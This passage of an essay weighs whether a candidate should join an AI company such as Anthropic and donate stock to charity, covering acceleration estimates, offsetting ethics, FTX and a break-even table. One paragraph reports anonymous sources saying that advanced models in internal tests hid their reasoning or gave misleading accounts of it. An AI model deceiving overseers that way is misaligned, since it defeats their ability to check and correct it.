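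A small share of an enormous harm can still be large. The gift is also a small share of a large total. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out entirely. An equal share is also a poor estimate of what any particular job contributes. A researcher who finds a better way to train models might save the company weeks, while a new HR hire might not noticeably speed it up.

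AI systems now do much of the work that staff used to do, which could make an extra employee matter less or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company's AI agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. If agents could do most of a candidate's job, hiring the candidate would add little. But if the company still needs people to choose experiments and check results, each of those people directs far more work than before. The amount of code is a crude measure of progress, but it suggests that a good research engineer could speed up progress more now than in 2023. The effect of hiring someone in HR or sales is harder to guess.

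Safety work may also be falling behind. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's amended share filing, the company warned that AI could improve the company's models faster than it can develop and test safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed a large increase in its research speed only later. It also said it might soon reach the threshold in its safety policy for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, though no existing model had crossed it. It expected people to remain involved in development for the foreseeable future. A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound impressive, but it also has a legal duty to disclose risks.

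Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 at 60%. After that, human staff might matter much less to the pace of AI progress. Someone who joins in December 2026 would therefore speed up AI mostly in the last years when people still set the pace, and would start doing so about a year before their first matched gift.

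### Whether worried employees can change the company

Some people hope to offset the harm by making the company more careful from within. Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan argued over this in *Debate*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. They assigned the sides at random and spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion.

Pace had to argue that working for such a company can be ethical. He accepted that the companies risk human extinction, and he defended working there only in a few cases. These were people with a concrete plan to prevent the catastrophe, people who would limit the damage from inside and resign publicly if they had to, senior staff who would use their position to warn the public, and, with more doubt, a handful of people who would hold on to power so that it did not all go to others. He did not include earning money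 to give away, so an account manager who donates millions would not qualify unless they also had some other plan.

Chan replied that such cases are very rare. He argued that money and status already draw too many people to these companies and make it hard for them to think clearly once inside. Chan and Pace both guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people fitted any of the exceptions, out of thousands who had joined while citing safety concerns. Pace suggested that a new employee could appoint three trusted friends, check in with them every quarter and agree to resign if two of them said so. Chan doubted that many people would accept this, or that companies would hire those who did.

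Employees have had some successes. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours says that current OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Its other examples are Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both took these roles after leaving OpenAI, where they had worked on governance or policy rather than in a job like sales. In its career review, 80,000 Hours treats the chance to influence a company's culture as a bonus and advises against making it a main reason to join.

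If everyone who worries about AI refused to work at AI companies, the companies would have fewer people willing to object. A worried employee on a product team may hear about a reckless decision before outsiders do, and colleagues may listen to their objections. But a junior employee is unlikely to see the most sensitive information, and may be able to blow the whistle only once before the company moves them away from important work.

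Owning stock can also make an employee's judgement seem less independent. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one commenter particularly wanted him to take no equity, so that he would visibly have as little conflict of interest as possible. Someone who joins in order to donate their equity cannot turn it down. They have less personal interest in the share price than a colleague who keeps their equity, but the charities they care about would still receive less if the price fell.

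### Whether faster AI could be a good thing

Some people at these companies don't think acceleration is harmful. AI might help cure cancer or other diseases, and people will die waiting for those cures. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today and thinks a catastrophe is unlikely could reasonably accept a little more risk to get a cure a year earlier. But this person would have less reason to donate to AI safety. A donor who gives to safety groups because the field is running out of time cannot easily claim that acceleration is good.

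Another argument is that slowing down now might make progress more sudden later. If researchers paused while manufacturers kept making chips, developers could eventually use all the extra computing power at once, leaving society less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but noted that OpenAI's use of the argument was hard to reconcile with Sam Altman's attempts to expand the supply of computing power. Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so the companies seem unlikely to leave many chips idle.

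A commenter on Pace and Chan's debate thought both had assumed too quickly that capabilities research is bad. Researchers may need to build more capable systems before they can learn how to make them safe. If so, it would be a mistake to leave capabilities research to people who don't care about safety. This argument applies better to some researchers than to most other staff. A recruiter could help by hiring good safety researchers, but most of the company's growth has no such direct connection with safety.

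### Whether the most careful company should lead

The case for joining Anthropic in particular is that somebody will build powerful AI, and the world will be safer if the most careful company gets there first. That company could then study dangerous models before others had them, warn governments and set standards that rivals copy. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, has already influenced the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following year.

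Another commenter on the debate compared safety-minded AI staff to the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project because they feared the Nazis would build an atomic bomb first. Pace answered that safety should justify joining only if the team has a concrete plan for preventing disaster. He thought a team still looking for a plan lends its effort and good name to the dangerous project. The Nazis also turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. AI companies do have strong rivals, but even so, fear can make people move faster than they need to.

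The argument also works only if an extra employee widens the careful company's lead instead of speeding everyone up. Anthropic competes with its rivals for staff, chips and investment, so its growth may hold them back a little. But its successes may frighten them into spending more, and its ideas can leak to them. Nobody has a good estimate of whether Anthropic's growth slows its rivals more than it speeds them up.

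The candidate then has to decide whether Anthropic is careful enough. According to the cover of its S-1, Anthropic must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that Anthropic will not slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks the filing considerably understates the danger.

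People inside the companies have doubts as well. More than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. In internal tests, the most advanced models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources cannot be assumed to represent their thousands of colleagues, but they know things about these models that a candidate cannot easily find out.

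If the companies keep their strongest models for internal use, product staff will be less involved with the most dangerous systems, though revenue from their products will still help fund those systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

80,000 Hours advises candidates to judge a company more by decisions that required sacrifice than by its statements. The spokesperson mentioned one such decision, saying that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Candidates could ask how long the delay lasted and what Anthropic gave up. They should also ask former employees, since current ones are more likely to believe in the company's plans.

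A candidate convinced Anthropic should lead AI development does not need the donation to justify a job there, because helping the company would be good in itself. But the same conviction would count against taking a similar job at OpenAI, however much stock they planned to donate.

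## Whether donations can justify a job that may do harm

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the overall benefits seem greater. It compares pursuing such a career to killing one person and using their organs to save five others, which almost everyone thinks would be wrong even though five deaths are worse than one.

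Even people who care only about consequences have reasons to be wary of harmful jobs. Such a job can damage a whole movement's reputation, and working among people who see nothing wrong with it may weaken the donor's ideals. Someone who calculates that a job would do enormous good has probably overestimated it, because the options that look best are often the ones with the largest errors in their favor. The donor may also be wrong that only consequences matter. In a survey of 931 philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, only 24% accepted or leaned towards this view, known as consequentialism.

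80,000 Hours allows exceptions. Its rough impression is that many philosophers would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large, though some would accept 10 times and others would want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough. Its main example is a financier who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. 80,000 Hours estimated that the gift does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, and put the harm of a typical finance job at about $70,000, which makes the good more than 50 times the harm.

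Nobody can show a ratio like that for an AI job, so it matters whether the harm is a side effect, and it probably is. The donor's stock would be worth more if AI turned out to be safe, whereas the surgeon can't get the organs without killing someone. But the people at risk from AI have not consented, and 80,000 Hours treats that as a reason to refuse the job when the benefits are less than 100 times the harm. Applied strictly, this would rule out a lot of ordinary work, such as delivery driving, which also endangers strangers without their consent. But societies have settled how much danger drivers may cause, and have barely begun to do so for AI companies.

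### The lesson of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was once the best-known example of earning to give. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. 80,000 Hours (2023) regretted presenting him as a model and revised much of its advice. It now uses him as a warning, is more sceptical of very ambitious earning to give, and tells readers to limit possible harm before trying to do good. It also talks less about doing "the most good", because it thinks his naive maximising may have contributed to the collapse.

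Selling subscriptions to Claude is not fraud, but a donor who expects to do enormous good with the money has a motive to excuse whatever produces it, as Bankman-Fried may have done. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* called earning to give through capabilities work "even more reprehensible" than stealing from FTX's customers to fund charities. When another reader objected, the commenter conceded that the average capabilities researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried did, but thought that founding a company like OpenAI was substantially worse than what he did.

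### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" imagines George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, someone keener will take the job and push the research harder. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. An engineer who fears AI but joins an AI company because someone more reckless would otherwise take the job is in a similar position, except that the engineer could easily find other work.

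A consequentialist might answer that George would feel so guilty that accepting the job would be worse overall. Williams thought this answer failed because, if taking the job is otherwise best, consequentialists should regard the guilt as irrational and give it little weight.

Williams did not think people should always refuse to take part in harm. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners but offer to free 19 if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. MacAskill points out that even Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But Williams denied that comparing the number of deaths makes the answer obvious.

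MacAskill replies to the George case that integrity depends on what a person is really committed to. Someone who opposes oil companies because they heat the planet would be mistaken to refuse an oil job if taking it and donating the pay would reduce the heating. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to pay for Karl Marx's research. By the same reasoning, an AI company employee who aims to prevent a catastrophe can keep their integrity if the job and the donation together make one less likely. But someone who thinks nobody should be building these systems yet, whatever good comes of it, would lose their integrity by taking the job.

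### Whether a donation can cancel the risk

A gift to AI safety might cancel any harm the job does, rather than just outweigh it, as some travellers try to cancel the emissions from a flight. Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when a person may impose a risk and then remove an equal one, and concluded that the answer depends on how the person removes it.

In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Brian Berkey describes Barry and Cullity's examples. A man's boat trip releases enough toxin into a river to cause one expected death from cancer downstream. If he also runs a machine that extracts the same amount of toxin, nobody is worse off and the trip is acceptable. If he instead pays a neighbour to cancel an equally dirty trip, Barry and Cullity think his own trip is still wrong, though the river is just as clean. On their view, he can't offset his harm by preventing harm that somebody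 else would have done, or by doing a clean-up he already owed. A donor who believes they must give away a tenth of their income anyway therefore could not count that tenth towards offsetting harm from their job.

Someone who takes an AI job and funds bed nets protects children from malaria but does nothing for the other people whom the job puts in slightly more danger. The donation may still do far more good than the job does harm. A donation to AI safety can lower the risk for everyone the job endangers. If it lowers that risk by more than the job adds, the people at risk would want the donor to take the job, as MacAskill argued about an oil engineer.

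However, much AI safety work resembles paying the neighbour to stay at home. Campaigning for rules against reckless releases and doing research that makes other companies' models safer both prevent harm that those companies would cause. Detecting new pathogens is closer to cleaning the river, because it protects people no matter who caused the outbreak. A donor who agrees with Barry and Cullity might therefore prefer to fund such defences, even if they address only some of the dangers.

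Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity are too strict. Suppose the boater could spend $100 on removing all of his toxin, or $50 on removing half of it and $50 on stopping the neighbour. The second plan leaves the river cleaner, so Berkey thinks it cannot be wrong. He would require the boater to spend at least the cost of a full clean-up, on whatever combination reduces the risk most.

Berkey thinks people should not profit from the wrongdoing of others, though. Carbon offsets are cheap largely because most people who should buy them don't, so he thinks those who do should pay far more than the market price. Similarly, a dollar can do a lot for AI safety partly because the industry has neglected it. If every employee paid to cancel their own share of the risk, the cheapest projects would soon run out. On Berkey's view, an AI donor should probably give well beyond the amount needed to offset their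 own share.

Others doubt that cancelling a harm is ever as good as not causing it. In *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), Dan Baras rejects the idea that an average American could pay $210 a year to emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide without guilt. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objected that offsetting may not save the same people whom emissions harm. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity replied that changing who ends up suffering is different from making anyone's prospects worse. If that is right, a safety donor only has to ensure that nobody faces a greater risk overall.

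Berkey also offers some support to the bed-net donor. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, he argued that someone who has wronged unfairly advantaged people may have stronger reasons to fight malaria in poor countries than to compensate those they wronged. But AI endangers the poor as well as the rich, so his argument answers only part of the objection.

### A break-even example

An invented example shows how a candidate could weigh the harm against the donations, if they accept doing so. Suppose a company of 5,300 people brings powerful AI forward by 180 days in total, so the average employee's share is about 49 minutes. Suppose also that the employee's donations and the match send $4.5 million to AI safety, as for the later hire with $9 million of stock in the earlier example. The job does more good than harm if bringing powerful AI forward by 49 minutes does less harm than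 $4.5 million of safety donations does good. At the same rate, bringing it forward by a full day would have to do less harm than about $130 million of donations does good.

The table changes some of the assumptions. It uses the earlier estimates of how much harm and giving a recruiter and a specialist researcher add after accounting for replacements. It also assumes the researcher has 20 times the average effect on the company's pace and gives five times the average gift.

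| | Time lost | Gift, in today's safety dollars | Job pays if a day is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employee | 49 minutes | $4.5 million | $130 million |
| Recruiter | 9 minutes | $2.5 million | $380 million |
| Specialist researcher | 9.5 hours | $14.6 million | $37 million |
| Average employee, after safety funding triples | 49 minutes | $1.5 million | $44 million |
| Average employee who gives up safety work worth $3.5 million | 49 minutes | $1 million | $29 million |

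The researcher gives the most but has the weakest case of the three jobs. The recruiter's case looks strong partly because the example assumes a recruiter earns average pay. If the recruiter gave a third as much, the job would break even at about $130 million, the same as the average employee's. Anyone who could do good safety work should be especially careful, because if that work were worth more than $4.5 million, the average employee's donations could not justify the job, however little a day mattered.

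A moral threshold changes the answer even more. If the good has to be twice the harm, the average employee's limit falls to $66 million a day. If it has to be five times the harm, the limit is $26 million, and at 100 times it is $1.3 million.

### What a day is worth

One way to value an extra day is by the work the safety field could do in it. Philanthropists are giving AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion this year, or $4.4 million a day. If an extra day were worth only $4.4 million, the donations would do about 30 times as much good as the job did harm. But governments and the companies' own safety teams would also gain a day, and some work takes time regardless of funding. A day in which researchers can study a dangerous model before its release might also be worth far more than a day now.

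Published estimates are scarce. In *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a forum thread about artificial general intelligence, one respondent assumed a 10% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone. A day's delay would then give each living person a 10% chance of one more day of life. The respondent valued this at $500 million, based on what GiveWell would pay to extend life. At that rate, a donor would need to give GiveWell's charities about $17 million to make up for AGI arriving 49 minutes sooner, nearly four times the gift in the example.

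That estimate seems to contain a mistake. It apparently counts 10 million extra years of life at $50 each, but a tenth of eight billion days is only about 2.2 million years, worth $110 million at the same price. With that correction, the average employee's donations would just about justify the job.

The calculation also leaves out the main reason to want a delay, which is to make the catastrophe less likely. At 80,000 Hours' older figure of seven lives saved for $50,000, the $130 million break-even sum would save about 18,500 lives if donated for bed nets. A day's delay would save as many, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by a little over two in a million, or about 0.08 percentage points over a year of delay. A bed-net donor who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by more than this should turn down the job in the example, even without counting future generations.

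Someone who donates to AI safety doesn't need to put a dollar value on lives, because the donation and the job affect the same risk. They only need to know how many dollars of safety funding would reduce that risk as much as a one-day delay would. Nobody has a good estimate of that amount either.

A delay might even do harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone alive now will die without a great advance in medicine. Someone who also cares about future generations would see a catastrophe as a much greater loss and have less reason to hurry.

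*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that AI arriving on a medium timeline would make the future 30–50% more valuable than a short timeline would, and 55–90% more valuable than a long one would. Fast progress makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, while slow progress gives authoritarian governments more influence. If those estimates are right, the value of delay depends on when AI would otherwise arrive, and the many forecasters who now expect it very soon have more reason to want a delay.

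### Whether to trust your own judgement

People who ask strangers for advice get conflicting answers. Ehrenborg advised one forum user to take a high-paid job because the next candidate probably wouldn't donate much. He suggested that the user then spend perhaps 100 hours studying questions such as when superintelligence will arrive and whether humans will stay in control. For a job at an AI company, it would be better to study first, because the answers also determine how much harm the job does. Another user asked in *Comparing the Impact of Donating a Portion of Income* about working for the arms maker Lockheed Martin and giving away much of the pay. The reply was "to first approximation, just don't do it".

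The candidate also has a lot to gain from concluding that the donations justify the job. A new hire who pledges the most that Anthropic will match still keeps three quarters of their stock. 80,000 Hours advises particular caution when the person deciding would gain money, influence or status from the harm.

Once someone has taken the job, unvested stock makes it hard to leave. If a new hire receives $6 million of stock that vests evenly over four years and leaves after one year, they lose $4.5 million of stock, and charity loses $2.25 million in pledges and matches. A donor may also find it harder than an ordinary employee to notice that they are staying for the money, because they can tell themselves that they are staying for the charities.

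Employees' views may change too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith worried that the company could become an echo chamber and that his equity could make him less willing to harm its commercial prospects. He had already published many of his views on AI and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he would not promise to resist every argument that moved him closer to his colleagues' views, because some of those arguments might be right. This makes drift hard to detect, because it feels like learning to the person whose views are changing.

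Carlsmith took a job shaping Claude's character, which he could do without holding stock. He did not rule out giving up his equity later. He also distinguished between paying everyone at AI companies in cash and doing so only for safety staff, whose judgement about risk matters most. A donor who needs the equity can reduce the conflict of interest by moving shares into a donor-advised fund as soon as the rules allow and asking the fund to sell them. After the sale, a fall in the share price would not reduce what charities receive from those shares, but it would still reduce the value of the donor's unvested stock.

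MacAskill suggested announcing the plan publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or signing a legally binding deed to give. These safeguards protect the donation but do little to help the donor leave the job. A large pledge of unvested stock could make resigning harder, because the charities would lose more. Savings outside the company make leaving easier. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its stock lost value.

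Before starting, a candidate can also write down what would make them quit, such as the company releasing a model that failed its own safety tests or abandoning a particular commitment, and give a copy to friends outside the industry. To test their motives, they can promise those friends to donate everything the job pays above their next best offer. If the job then seems less appealing, that suggests they wanted some of the extra money for themselves.

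None of this is foolproof. Todd wrote in *My updates after FTX* that prosecutors had charged several people whom he and others "thought deeply shared our values". If the people around Bankman-Fried could misjudge him, a donor's friends might also miss a gradual change in the donor.

The forum dispute over "selling out" was partly about whether friends should criticise one another's career choices at all. The post asked effective altruists not to do so unless invited, because outsiders rarely know a person's reasons and people respond badly to unsolicited advice. After people objected, its author explained that the request was meant to protect safety staff, and that engineers who chose capabilities work when they had good alternatives seemed to be acting wrongly.

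Several commenters thought even the narrower request went too far. One said they would warn a person who planned to drive drunk, even if that person didn't want advice. Another argued that the same request, applied to FTX, would have discouraged people from questioning its staff, and that employees need to know when others think their work is dangerous. A third recalled meeting an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%, but seemed to have thought little about safety.

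If critics shun these employees, they may have only their colleagues to listen to, which would make drift more likely. A candidate can invite honest criticism from people who oppose the job and have nothing to gain from the donations, both before signing the contract and before each large block of stock vests.
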